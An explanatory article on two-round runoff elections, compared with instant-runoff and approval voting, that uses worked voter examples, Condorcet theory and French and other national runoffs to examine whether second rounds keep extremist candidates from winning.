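# Two-round elections and extremist candidates, compared with instant-runoff and approval voting

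## How do two-round, instant-runoff and approval elections work, and who counts as an extremist?

A two-round election fills a single office or seat in up to two votes, held days or weeks apart. All the candidates stand in the first vote. If nobody does well enough to win outright, the leading candidates meet in a second vote, or runoff, whose winner is elected. France elects its president and the National Assembly, the lower house of its parliament, this way, and the larger Italian towns elect their mayors by a version of it.

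Many people credit two-round elections with keeping extremists out of power. They argue that a candidate with a devoted minority and a hostile majority may lead a crowded first round but will lose the runoff. Critics reply that the first round can eliminate a moderate whom most people would have accepted, and some of them prefer instant-runoff or approval voting, which need only one polling day. Who is right depends partly on the exact rules and partly on which of at least three meanings of "extremist" is used.

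### Four ways to fill one seat

Suppose 100 people vote for one seat. Their opinions run along a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). Abel stands at 3, Baker at 5 and Cole at 9, and every voter prefers the closest candidate.

| Number of voters | Their position | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | Abel | Baker | Cole |
| 27 | 5 | Baker | Abel | Cole |
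| 8 | 6.5 | Baker | Cole | Abel |
| 40 | 8 | Cole | Baker | Abel |

Under plurality voting, each person casts one vote in a single round, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. For example, Cole wins with 40 votes if Baker gets 35 and Abel gets 25. Britain, Canada and India elect their lower houses this way.

Under the two-round system, 40 votes are not enough to win outright. In its most common form, the top-two runoff, only the two leading candidates, here Cole and Baker, go on to a second vote. Abel's 25 supporters can then back either of them or stay at home, and what they do is called vote transfer. If all 25 vote for Baker, Baker wins by 60 to 40. Baker needs only six of them if the rest abstain and nobody else changes sides.

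Instant-runoff voting reaches a similar result in one trip to the polls. Voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the one with the fewest and transfer those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, repeating this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still being counted. Officials eliminate Abel, 25 ballots move to Baker, and Baker again wins by 60 to 40. A ballot with no remaining choices drops out of the count, much as a voter who skips the second round does. Americans usually call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting and the British call it the alternative vote.

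With three candidates, and voters who neither change their minds nor drop out, the top-two runoff and instant-runoff voting always pick the same winner. With four, they may pick different winners because instant-runoff voting removes one candidate at a time. For example, candidates A, B, C and D might get 34, 30, 26 and 10 first choices. If all ten of D's ballots pass to C, C rises to 36 and B is eliminated next, leaving A and C. A top-two runoff would have put A and B in the final.

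Approval voting has no ranking and no second round. Voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, each mark counts as one vote, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The table of preferences does not settle the result, because a ranking does not show which candidates a voter finds acceptable. If all voters mark everyone within three points of their own position, Baker wins with 100 marks to Abel's 52 and Cole's 48. If they all mark only their favourite, the totals are the same as under plurality voting and Cole wins.

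### The French rule and other variants

France elects the 577 members of its National Assembly under a form of the two-round system that differs from a top-two runoff in ways that matter for extremists. According to *rationaliser l’organisation des scrutins en cas de candidature unique au second tour* (Masset, 2026), a report for the French Senate's law committee, a candidate needs more than half of the votes cast and the votes of at least a quarter of registered voters to win in the first round. At 40 per cent turnout, a candidate with 60 per cent of the vote has the support of only 24 per cent of registered voters and has to go through a second round.

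Any candidate whose first-round votes equal at least 12.5 per cent of registered voters may stand in that second round. If only one candidate reaches that threshold, the runner-up may stand too, and if nobody does, the top two go on. The candidate with the most votes in the second round wins, even without a majority. According to the Assemblée nationale's 2023 fact sheet *L'élection des députés*, the second round takes place on the Sunday after the first.

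The threshold is 12.5 per cent of registered voters, not of votes cast, so it is harder to reach when turnout is low. If Abel, Baker and Cole stand in a constituency with 150 registered voters, of whom 100 vote, the threshold is 18.75 votes and all three qualify. If 250 voters are registered and 100 vote, the threshold is 31.25 votes, so Abel no longer qualifies and Baker and Cole go to a top-two runoff. At 50 per cent turnout, a candidate needs a quarter of the votes cast. Parliament set the present threshold in a law of July 1976, according to a minister's reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 38699*. Earlier thresholds were lower, at 5 per cent in 1958 and 10 per cent from 1966, and let more candidates through.

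A candidate who qualifies may still withdraw. Masset notes that in three constituencies in 2022, a withdrawal left only one candidate on the ballot, and the authorities still had to hold the second round. If three candidates qualify and none withdraws, all three compete in the runoff, and Cole could win with the same 40 votes that win under plurality voting.

For this reason the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, does not count the French form as truly majoritarian. It calls it a "majority-plurality" system and reserves "majority-runoff" for the form with two candidates. But Bormann and Golder's *Democratic Electoral Systems Around the World, 1946-2020* puts both forms in one family of absolute-majority systems, together with instant-runoff voting. French presidential elections do use the top-two runoff. So do elections to Congress in California and Washington, where the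 second vote goes ahead even if somebody wins a majority in the first. In Mali, according to International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*, voters in districts with two to seven seats choose between party lists, and the two leading lists compete again 21 days later.

### Which parliaments use two rounds

The *Electoral System Design Database* from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, records how countries elect their parliaments. It covers 217 countries and territories and lists 17 that use only a two-round system: Bahrain, the Central African Republic, the Comoros, Cuba, France, Gabon, Haiti, Iran, Kiribati, Mali, Montserrat, North Korea, the Republic of the Congo, Tunisia, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Some of these entries may be out of date, since North Korea's is from 2005 and Uzbekistan filled half of its lower house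 from party lists in 2024. Chad, Egypt and Lithuania combine two-round contests with party lists, and the database classes Lithuania as a mixed system. The Czech Republic elects its upper house in two rounds.

In Cuba, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the ruling party in effect decides who can stand, so runoffs there don't test whether voters would reject an extremist. France is the only large, long-established democracy among the 17 on the list, which is why so much of the evidence on legislatures is French. Instant-runoff voting has two entries, Australia and Papua New Guinea, and approval voting has none, so the comparison with these methods is also uneven.

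The past offers more cases. Rottwilm (2015), in *Electoral System Reform in Early Democratisers*, argues that scholars have wrongly assumed plurality voting to be the usual starting point in Western Europe, when most of its states elected their parliaments in two rounds before they moved to proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. Rottwilm dates the two-round period as follows:

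| Country | Start of two-round elections | Law introducing proportional representation |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1831 | 1899 |
| Netherlands | 1848 | 1917 |
| Switzerland | 1850 | 1918 |
| Italy | 1861 | 1919 |
| Germany | 1871 | 1918 |
| Norway | 1905 | 1919 |

Germany and Italy had top-two runoffs. Belgium, Switzerland and Norway allowed more than two candidates in the final round, and the Netherlands switched to top-two runoffs after 1896. France has abandoned the two-round system and returned to it more than once. It restored two rounds in 1927 after a period of proportional representation, and used single-round proportional representation for the 1986 election.

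A second group of countries adopted two-round elections around the end of the Cold War. Algeria used them in 1991. An undated ACE Project list, clearly some decades old, includes over thirty parliaments elected this way, among them those of Albania, Belarus, Hungary, Macedonia, Moldova and Ukraine. All six countries have since changed their rules. Hungary kept a second round for its single-seat districts until the 2010 election.

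Presidential elections, by contrast, have moved toward the two-round system. Bormann and Golder find that it was used in 6 per cent of democratic presidential elections in the 1950s and 66 per cent in the 2010s. In France, the argument over how to elect the Assembly continues. LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) reported that Raphaël Glucksmann, a candidate for president in 2027, has promised to bring in proportional representation before dissolving the Assembly.

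### The median voter and the Condorcet loser

Theories about runoffs and extremists mostly place voters and candidates on a line, as the table above does, and they share a small vocabulary.

Voters have single-peaked preferences if each has a favourite point on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. This rules out a left-wing voter who ranks Cole above Baker and Baker above a candidate at the voter's own position. It does not determine whether a voter at 5 prefers a candidate at 3 or one at 9, since these lie on opposite sides. The voters in the table meet a stricter condition, because they rank candidates by distance alone.

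The median voter has half the electorate on each side when voters are lined up in order of opinion. In the example, the 50th and 51st voters from the left are both at 5, so the median position is 5.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every rival one against one, and a Condorcet loser is one who would lose to every rival. The terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Voters' rankings are enough to work out these results without holding separate votes. Baker would beat Abel by 75 to 25 and Cole by 60 to 40, so Baker is the Condorcet winner. Cole would also lose to Abel, by 52 to 48, and so is the Condorcet loser despite having the most first choices.

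If voters go by distance alone, the candidate nearer to the median voter wins each duel. For example, the point halfway between Abel and Cole is 6. Everyone to the left of it prefers Abel and everyone to the right prefers Cole. The median voter and everyone further left are to the left of 6, so a majority prefers Abel. The same reasoning works for any pair, so the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest to the median voter and the Condorcet loser is the one furthest away.

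Under the weaker condition of single-peaked preferences, the middle candidate of three can still never be the Condorcet loser. For Baker to lose to both Abel and Cole, more than half of the voters would have to put Abel first and more than half would have to put Cole first, which is impossible. But Baker can lose a real election by getting too few first choices, a problem known as the centre squeeze.

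### Far from the middle, or rejected by the majority

In the example, Cole is an extremist on any reading, because Cole is four points from the median voter, is further out than anyone else, and loses every duel. But being far from the median voter and being a Condorcet loser are different properties, even when voters go by distance alone, because the result of a duel depends on who else is standing and a candidate's distance from the median voter does not.

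If Abel moves from 3 to 0 and nothing else changes, Cole is still at 9, four points from the median voter. But the 27 voters at 5 are now closer to Cole than to Abel, so Cole would beat Abel by 75 to 25, and Abel becomes the Condorcet loser. If Baker then does not stand, Cole is the Condorcet winner, although neither Cole's programme nor the voters have changed.

Conversely, a moderate can be the Condorcet loser. If Abel is at 4, Baker at 5 and Cole at 6.5, all three are moderates, and Cole, only a point and a half from the median voter, is the first choice of 48 people. But Cole would lose to both Baker and Abel by 52 to 48. Ties aside, any three candidates on a line include one who would lose to each of the others one-on-one, so even three near-identical centrists include a Condorcet loser. The term also doesn't measure how strongly voters object to a candidate. Cole, two votes short of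 a tie with each rival, has the same status as a Condorcet loser whom nine in ten voters detest.

Voters also care about things other than a candidate's position on the line. A centrist convicted of fraud might lose to everybody, and an engaging radical might beat a dull moderate. It is therefore clearer to use "extremist" for a candidate far from the median voter and "Condorcet loser" for one who would lose every head-to-head contest. Arguments for runoffs often start with claims about extremists and then draw conclusions about Condorcet losers, a step that needs its own justification.

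Party labels such as "far right" or "far left" are a third, looser usage. Journalists, officials and scholars assign them based on a party's ideas, history and allies, usually for the country as a whole. A label does not measure how far a candidate is from the median voter of a particular constituency, or show how a majority there would vote in a two-candidate contest. Marine Le Pen, the leading figure of the National Rally, which most of the press describes as far right, won her constituency in the first round in 2024 with more than half the vote. She was therefore the Condorcet winner among those who voted and, if their opinions lie on a line, the median voter's favourite. Anyone counting extremists in a parliament still has to start from labels, because official results are reported by party. Placing parties on a single line is also a simplification, since a party may be near the median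 voter on pensions and far away on immigration.

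## Why does a second round stop a candidate whom most voters reject?

The usual defence of runoffs comes down to a short argument about Condorcet losers. Suppose that a candidate, E, is one. The argument has four premises:

1. Whichever rival E faces, more people prefer the rival than prefer E.
2. The election ends in a vote between E and one rival.
3. People who prefer the rival are as likely to vote as people who prefer E.
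4. Everyone who votes picks the finalist they prefer.

If all four are true, E loses. If E reaches the final, more voters prefer the other finalist, so E loses. E cannot win outright in the first vote, because more than half of the voters would have to put E first. E would then beat every rival one-on-one and would not be a Condorcet loser.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, apply the same reasoning to instant-runoff voting, where the last count is also between two candidates. They add that a Condorcet loser could win under some ways of handling ties, but not if ties are broken at random.

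The proof does not rely on a left-right scale or a median voter, so it applies to any Condorcet loser, extremist or not. It uses only E's duel against the other finalist, so E can lose a runoff without being a Condorcet loser.

### Plurality voting gives no such guarantee

In the example of Abel, Baker and Cole, Cole's win under plurality voting shows a weakness that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda pointed out in 1784. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) retells Borda's own example, which has 21 voters and three candidates. A wins with eight votes to B's seven and C's six, although all 13 people who voted for B or C put A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to the weakest of the three.

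How often plurality voting elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to each rival one-on-one, depends on the electorate. Doi and Nakamura cite a calculation by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters and three candidates, in which plurality voting elects the Condorcet loser in 4.7 per cent of the cases where one exists. The voters' rankings come from a probability model, so the figure is a poor guide to countries where two similar parties regularly divide one side's vote.

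Some single-round methods also guarantee that a Condorcet loser never wins. One is the rule Borda proposed, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Doi and Nakamura recall that it is the only points system with this guarantee. They also prove that, among the other points systems, none is safer than another in every electorate. Borda's rule is equivalent to giving one point for first place and half a point for second. If second place is worth 0.499 of a point instead, the rule elects the Condorcet loser in some electorates where plurality voting would not.

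In a well-known American case, the 1970 Senate election in New York, the Conservative Party's James Buckley won with a plurality while two more liberal opponents, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split 60 per cent of the vote. *Preventing Social Disappointment in Elections* (2018) treats Buckley as a Condorcet loser who won because the majority was divided. That is plausible, but the ballots cannot confirm it because they recorded only one choice each. Some of Goodell's supporters may have preferred Buckley to Ottinger, a Democrat, since Goodell was a sitting Republican senator.

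### One hundred voters and four candidates

In a four-candidate race, a runoff can keep the weakest candidate from winning but still fail to elect the strongest. Suppose that 100 people vote and the candidates, from left to right, are L, C, R and E.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | L | C | R | E |
| 13 | C | L | R | E |
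| 12 | C | R | L | E |
| 17 | R | C | E | L |
| 30 | E | R | C | L |

Under plurality voting, E wins with 30 votes, ahead of L with 28, C with 25 and R with 17. But E is the Condorcet loser, because E would lose head-to-head to L by 53 to 47 and to both C and R by 70 to 30.

A top-two runoff puts E against L. All 25 of C's supporters prefer L to E, and all 17 of R's prefer E to L, so L wins by 53 to 47. The runoff stops E, as defenders of the system promise. But C, who came third and was eliminated, would have beaten L by 72 to 28, R by 53 to 47 and E by 70 to 30. R would also have beaten L, by 59 to 41. L would beat only E head-to-head, so the runoff elects the second-weakest of the four. Instant-runoff voting would elect C here, and so would approval voting if everyone approved their two favourites.

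The choice of opponent also affects how easily E could win if some of the opponent's supporters stayed home. E would beat C only if at least 41 of C's 70 supporters in the final did so, but would beat L if seven of L's 53 did.

The guarantee may not apply if "most voters reject" means something other than losing every duel. McCune and Wilson give an example with 19 voters. Six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. C is eliminated with five first choices, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. But nine voters put A last, more than put B or C last, and A also has the lowest score under Borda's points system. The guarantee doesn't apply because there is no Condorcet loser: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

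Weak candidates seem to win rarely. McCune and Wilson used four measures to identify the weakest candidate in three-candidate instant-runoff contests. Their results also apply to a top-two runoff if voters behave the same way. In most of their models, the weakest candidate won at most 5 per cent of the time. In some simulations, the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters won more than 20 per cent of the time, but high rates arose only when the electorate was extremely polarised. They also prove that if every voter ranks all three candidates and preferences are single-peaked, the candidate whom most voters put last cannot win.

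### How many votes have to transfer

The premise that a final has two candidates fails in some French legislative contests, where a third may stay in. The premise that voters choose the finalist they prefer is fairly safe, because nobody gains by voting for the worse of two candidates. Preferences can change between the rounds, but the proof depends only on preferences on the second polling day. The premise about turnout is the weakest.

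Let *e* be E's votes in the first round and *m* the votes of the other finalist, M. Let *x* be the votes of all the eliminated candidates together. A share *a* of these passes to M, a share *b* passes to E, and the rest abstain or spoil their ballots. If both finalists keep their own voters and nobody new turns up, E ends with *e* + *bx* votes and M with *m* + *ax*. So E wins if

(*a* − *b*)*x* < *e* − *m*.

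The left side is M's net gain from transfers and the right side is E's lead after the first round. In the example, E leads L by two votes, and the eliminated candidates' 42 votes can transfer. L gains 25 of them and E gains 17, a net gain of eight for L, so L wins by six. If seven of C's 25 supporters stay at home, L's net gain falls to one and E wins by 47 to 46, although 53 of the 100 people still prefer L.

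The condition also shows why a crowded first round can help M. L trails by two votes with 42 to redistribute, so if everyone votes, L needs 23 of them, or 55 per cent. If E instead had 42 votes, M had 35 and the other candidates had 23, M would need 16 of the 23, or 70 per cent.

### Galam's warning about unequal abstention

Before the 2017 French presidential runoff, polls showed Marine Le Pen of the National Front losing to any likely opponent. Galam (2017), a physicist at Sciences Po in Paris who models elections, argued that she could win with only 40 to 45 per cent of voting intentions, even if no voters changed their minds.

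The calculation is similar to the one for the transfer condition. Let *I* be the share of people who intend to vote for Le Pen, *x* the proportion of them who do, and *y* the proportion of the opponent's intended voters who do. Le Pen receives *xI* and the opponent *y*(1 − *I*), so Le Pen wins if *I* exceeds *y*/(*x* + *y*). If both sides turn out equally, this threshold is one half. If 90 per cent of Le Pen's side votes and only 65 per cent of the other side does, it falls to 41.9 per cent, and 42 per cent of intentions gives Le Pen 50.07 per cent of the vote.

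Galam expected such a gap because most of Le Pen's voters wanted Le Pen to win, whereas many of the opponent's voters would be voting only to keep Le Pen out. Some of the opponent's potential voters might abstain rather than support a politician they had attacked throughout the campaign. Galam called this "unavowed abstention" and thought pollsters would miss it because people would not admit to it.

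According to the Fondation Robert Schuman (2017), a French think tank, Le Pen lost the second round to the centrist Emmanuel Macron by 33.9 per cent to 66.1. Turnout was 74.56 per cent, down from 77.77 per cent in the first round, and 11.5 per cent of those who went to the polls cast a blank or spoiled ballot.

After the election, Galam (2018) concluded in *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* that unequal abstention had hurt Le Pen. The last polls had given Le Pen 37 or 38 per cent. If 38 per cent was right, only 79 per cent of Le Pen's declared support became valid votes, compared with 94 per cent of Macron's. Galam attributes this difference to the televised debate a few days before the vote, in which Le Pen seemed aggressive and badly prepared. People who had been about to vote for Le Pen for the first time decided not to, and some who disliked both finalists decided to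 vote for Macron.

The turnout figures of 79 and 94 per cent are estimates that depend on the polls being right and on nobody switching sides in the last two days. A polling error of four points, or some late changes of mind, would produce the same result with equal turnout on both sides. An election-day survey by the pollster Harris (2017) found that 93 per cent of Le Pen's first-round voters stayed loyal and only 5 per cent abstained or cast a blank or spoiled ballot, which fits the idea that any losses were among her newer supporters. Galam's formula holds whatever the explanation, but it does not predict which side's voters will stay at home.

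### What French voters did in 2017 and 2022

Macron and Le Pen met in the runoffs of both 2017 and 2022, which allows a comparison of vote transfers to the same two finalists. The 2017 figures come from Ipsos' *Sociologie des électorats et profil des abstentionnistes* (2017), which combined a survey with results from 500 polling stations. The 2022 figures come from Elabe's *Sondage « Jour du vote »* (2022), an election-day survey. "Neither" covers abstention and blank or spoiled ballots.

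| Year | First-round choice | To Macron (%) | To Le Pen (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Jean-Luc Mélenchon (radical left) | 52 | 7 | 41 |
| 2017 | Benoît Hamon (Socialist) | 71 | 2 | 27 |
| 2017 | François Fillon (conservative) | 48 | 20 | 32 |
| 2017 | Nicolas Dupont-Aignan (nationalist right) | 27 | 30 | 43 |
| 2022 | Jean-Luc Mélenchon (radical left) | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| 2022 | Yannick Jadot (Green) | 68 | 8 | 24 |
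| 2022 | Valérie Pécresse (conservative) | 51 | 22 | 27 |
| 2022 | Éric Zemmour (far right) | 11 | 80 | 9 |

In 2017, about four in ten Mélenchon voters and a third of Fillon voters backed neither finalist. Both rates are higher than in the 100-voter example, where E wins if 28 per cent of C's supporters stay away. Le Pen still lost heavily, because very few of those who did back a finalist chose her. She had also finished the first round nearly a million votes behind Macron, so she needed to gain more from transfers than he did. Applying the Ipsos percentages to the four candidates' first-round totals gives Macron a net gain over Le Pen of about 6.7 million votes.

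In 2022 Macron's advantage was smaller. The Fondation Robert Schuman (2022) reports that Le Pen's second-round share rose by 7.56 points from 2017, to about 41.5 per cent. On Elabe's percentages, Macron made a net gain of only about 1.5 million votes from Mélenchon's 7.7 million voters, while Le Pen made a net gain of about 1.7 million from Zemmour's 2.5 million. These gains roughly cancelled out, so Macron's margin came from his first-round lead of 1.6 million and from people who had voted for other candidates.

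Turnout was unequal too, this time in the direction Galam had expected in 2017. Ifop's *Présidentielle 2022* (2022), a survey of 4,827 registered voters, found that 87 per cent of Le Pen's first-round voters and 85 per cent of Zemmour's took part in the runoff, but only 54 per cent of Mélenchon's. Turnout was highest among Macron's first-round voters, at 92 per cent. Ifop estimated that 46 per cent of Mélenchon's voters abstained, while Elabe put abstention and blank or spoiled ballots together at 44 per cent.

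Even so, the missing votes were too few to change the result. If the Mélenchon voters who backed neither finalist had split the same way as those who chose one, Macron's margin of about 5.5 million votes would have grown by about 1.2 million. People who had skipped the first round also helped Macron. Ifop found that 32 per cent of them voted in the second. Elabe looked at people who had abstained or cast a blank or spoiled ballot in the first round and then chose a finalist, and found that they preferred Macron by 64 to 36.

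A version of Galam's formula gives a rough measure of how safe Macron's runoff wins over Le Pen were. If all of Le Pen's voters had still turned out, nearly half of Macron's would have had to stay at home for her to win in 2017. In 2022, about 29 per cent would have been enough. Macron's support fell from 43.6 per cent of registered voters in 2017 to 38.5 per cent in 2022, according to *Éditorial. Une nouvelle géopolitique électorale ?* (2022), in the journal *Hérodote*. The editorial concludes that the republican front, the French practice of uniting behind whoever faces the far right, worked less well in 2022 than in 2017.

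The effect of abstention depends partly on why people abstain. In an Ipsos (2017) poll just before the 2017 runoff, 31 per cent of likely abstainers said their main reason was that they totally rejected both candidates, and 16 per cent said it was that Macron would win whatever they did. The second group would have a reason to vote if the race tightened, so this kind of abstention should shrink when Le Pen comes close to winning.

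Total rejection of both finalists is harder to interpret, because the ballots don't show whether a voter still prefers one of them. Someone who sees no difference between Macron and Le Pen was never part of the majority against Le Pen, so it would be a mistake to count that person among Macron's missing voters. In the 100-voter example, if the seven absent C supporters are indifferent between L and E, then more people prefer E to L than the reverse, and E is no longer a Condorcet loser. If they prefer L but cannot bring themselves to vote for L, E wins against the wishes of a majority.

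Surveys suggest that France has both kinds of voter. Ipsos (2022) found that 49 per cent of those planning a blank or spoiled ballot in the 2022 runoff totally rejected both finalists, while 25 per cent were tired of voting only to block somebody.

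## How do extremists reach the second round, and when do they win it?

Qualifying for a top-two runoff takes far fewer votes than winning one, and a majority that dislikes a candidate may be unable to keep them out of the runoff.

### How many votes are enough to qualify

A candidate with more than a third of the vote always reaches the second round. If E had more than a third and still finished outside the top two, at least two rivals would each have at least as many votes as E, and the three together would have more than the whole vote, which is impossible. This holds however many candidates stand and however well E's opponents work together. Exactly a third does not guarantee a place, because three candidates could tie.

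Whether a candidate with less than a third of the first-round vote reaches the second round depends on how the other votes divide. Suppose the front-runner takes 40 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for the extremist, E, and everyone else. To finish second, E needs more than 30 per cent against one other rival, more than 20 per cent against two equally strong rivals, more than 15 per cent against three and more than 10 per cent against five. An equal split suits E best, because E has to beat the strongest of these rivals. E's opponents can therefore raise the share E needs by uniting behind one candidate, but never above a third of the vote.

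### Crowded fields, protest votes and misleading polls

The 2002 French presidential election had sixteen candidates. Jacques Chirac, the conservative president, led the first round with 19.9 per cent. Jean-Marie Le Pen, the founder of the National Front and Marine Le Pen's father, came second with 16.9 per cent. Lionel Jospin, the Socialist prime minister, had 16.2 per cent and missed the runoff by fewer than 200,000 votes. Seven other left-wing candidates shared about 27 per cent. One of them, Christiane Taubira, whose party was in Jospin's government, won about 660,000 votes.

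Many of these votes were probably protests. The three Trotskyist candidates took 10.4 per cent between them, and few of their supporters can have expected a Trotskyist president. The last polls put Jospin at about 18 per cent and Le Pen at about 14, so left-wing voters could assume that Jospin would qualify however they voted. The polls were wrong by only two or three points for each man, a common error, but this was enough to reverse their order.

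Le Pen then lost the runoff to Chirac by 82.2 per cent to 17.8. He may still have changed the result, because earlier polls had suggested a close contest between Chirac and Jospin. An extremist with no chance of winning can give the other finalist an easy victory by eliminating a stronger opponent.

Romania's polls failed more badly in November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist who campaigned largely on TikTok, was in single figures in nearly all of them until the last days. Opponents have little reason to attack a candidate whom nobody expects to qualify, and voters have little reason to unite against one. Georgescu came first with 22.9 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right reformer, came second with 19.2 per cent, about 2,700 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the runoff, citing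 intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for Georgescu, who denied wrongdoing. It is therefore unknown whether he would have lost the runoff.

### The centre squeeze

A moderate can miss the runoff even when only three candidates run. Suppose L is on the left, C in the centre and E on the right, and 100 people vote.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
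| 38 | L | C | E |
| 11 | C | L | E |
| 14 | C | E | L |
| 37 | E | C | L |

C has 25 first choices and drops out. Of C's voters, 11 move to L and 14 to E, and E wins the runoff by 51 to 49. But C would have beaten E by 63 to 37 and L by 62 to 38. Everyone on the left and right ranks C second, but the first round counts only first choices. This is called the centre squeeze. Instant-runoff voting would also elect E.

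The guarantee from the previous section still holds. L would lose to both of the others, so L is the Condorcet loser, and the runoff keeps L from winning. The guarantee does not prevent a win by E, who would lose to C but beat L.

Suppose L is at 1 on a line, C is at 5 and E is at 9, and voters always prefer the closer candidate. The 49 voters to the left of 5 prefer L to E, and the 51 to the right prefer E to L, so E wins a runoff between the two. The median voter is just to the right of 5, which puts E almost four points away, while C is right beside that voter.

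A centrist can be squeezed out even when neither finalist is an extremist. Before the French presidential election of 2007, polls suggested that François Bayrou, a centrist, would beat either of the leading candidates in a runoff. He came third with 18.6 per cent, behind the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy on 31.2 and the Socialist Ségolène Royal on 25.9. Sarkozy then beat Royal by 53.1 to 46.9. The evidence for a squeeze comes from polls, as it does in most real elections.

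### Eight runoffs compared

The table gives results for eight runoffs in which the press or opponents called at least one finalist an extremist. It lists that candidate first, or the winner in Peru and Chile, where both finalists were called extremists.

"Needed" is the share of the eliminated candidates' votes that the named candidate had to gain to reach half the vote. "Gained" is the increase in the candidate's vote between rounds, as a share of the eliminated candidates' votes. Both are rough measures because they assume that the same people voted in both rounds, although turnout changes.

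| Election | Outcome | First round (%) | Second round (%) | Needed (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana 1991 (governor) | Extremist stopped | Duke 31.7, Edwards 33.8 | Duke 38.8, Edwards 61.2 | 53 | 21 |
| France 2002 | Extremist stopped | Le Pen 16.9, Chirac 19.9 | Le Pen 17.8, Chirac 82.2 | 52 | 1 |
| Romania 2025 | Extremist stopped | Simion 41.0, Dan 21.0 | Simion 46.4, Dan 53.6 | 24 | 14 |
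| Portugal 2026 | Extremist stopped | Ventura 23.5, Seguro 31.1 | Ventura 33.2, Seguro 66.8 | 58 | 21 |
| Brazil 2026 | Extremist stopped | F. Bolsonaro 47, Lula 45 | F. Bolsonaro 48.2, Lula 51.8 | about 38 | about 15 |
| Peru 2021 | Both far from the centre | Castillo 18.9, Fujimori 13.4 | Castillo 50.1, Fujimori 49.9 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Chile 2025 | Both far from the centre | Kast 23.9, Jara 26.9 | Kast 58.2, Jara 41.8 | 53 | 70 |
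| Brazil 2018 | Majority for a candidate called extreme | J. Bolsonaro 46.0, Haddad 29.3 | J. Bolsonaro 55.1, Haddad 44.9 | 16 | 37 |

Journalists apply most of the labels, and the candidates usually reject them. José Antonio Kast, André Ventura, George Simion and Jair Bolsonaro have all denied being far right. In 2013, Marine Le Pen threatened to sue people who called the National Front far right. France's interior ministry classes the party as far right, and in 2024 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that classification.

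### Runoffs that stopped an extremist

The label "extremist" is hardest to dispute for David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader who ran for governor of Louisiana as a Republican in 1991 and said that he had changed. In the runoff he faced Edwin Edwards, a Democratic former governor whom many voters thought corrupt. A popular bumper sticker read "Vote for the Crook. It's Important." Duke gained only about a fifth of the eliminated candidates' votes, although exit polls suggested that he won more than half of white voters.

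Louisiana may also have been a centre squeeze. Buddy Roemer, the sitting governor, finished third with 26.5 per cent. Most of Edwards's supporters would surely have preferred Roemer to Duke, and many of Duke's would have preferred him to Edwards, so he would probably have beaten either man one on one. Duke lost the runoff, but many voters disliked the choice it gave them.

In Romania's repeat election of May 2025, Simion, a nationalist, led by 20 points after the first round and needed only about a quarter of the eliminated candidates' votes to win. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, overtook him because turnout rose from 53 to 65 per cent and most of the extra votes went to Dan. Simion added about 1.5 million votes between the rounds and Dan added 4.2 million. Turnout also rose in the second round in France in 2002, from 72 to 80 per cent. In both cases the prospect of an extremist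 president brought out more opponents than supporters. That did not happen in France in 2017 or 2022, when turnout fell in the second round.

Ventura, leader of Chega, which most of the press describes as far right, reached Portugal's February 2026 presidential runoff with less than a quarter of the first-round vote. Luís Montenegro, the centre-right prime minister, endorsed neither finalist. António José Seguro, a moderate Socialist, still won almost four-fifths of the first-round votes that had gone to other candidates.

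Brazil's 2026 election was much closer. Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, led the first round with about 47 per cent to President Lula's 45, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Lula called the first-round result "unexpected", according to Euronews' *Brazil heads to a runoff presidential vote* (2026). The other candidates had won only about 8 per cent of the vote, and Lula won the runoff by taking most of it. Sandoval (2026), in *Lula da Silva gana las elecciones presidenciales en Brasil tras una remontada*, describes the comeback as unprecedented because the first-round leader had won every earlier Brazilian presidential runoff.

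Brazil is a debatable example of a runoff stopping an extremist. Bolsonaro won 48 per cent of the runoff vote, close to a majority, and many of his supporters regard Lula as the radical. Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled after a last-minute extension of voting hours led to chaos at some polling places, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

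### Runoffs between two candidates far from the centre

Eighteen people ran for president of Peru in 2021, and the two who reached the runoff had won less than a third of the valid votes between them. Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, ran for Free Peru, a self-described Marxist-Leninist party, though he denied being a communist. His opponent, Keiko Fujimori, defended the record of her father, Alberto, who had ruled as an authoritarian in the 1990s. The novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, a long-standing enemy of the Fujimoris, endorsed her as the lesser evil. Castillo won the runoff by about 44,000 votes. In December 2022 he tried to dissolve Congress, which removed him from office the same day.

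This runoff elected a candidate whom four in five voters had not chosen in the first round, and the same would have been true if Fujimori had won. A majority in a runoff shows only that more voters preferred the winner to one particular opponent.

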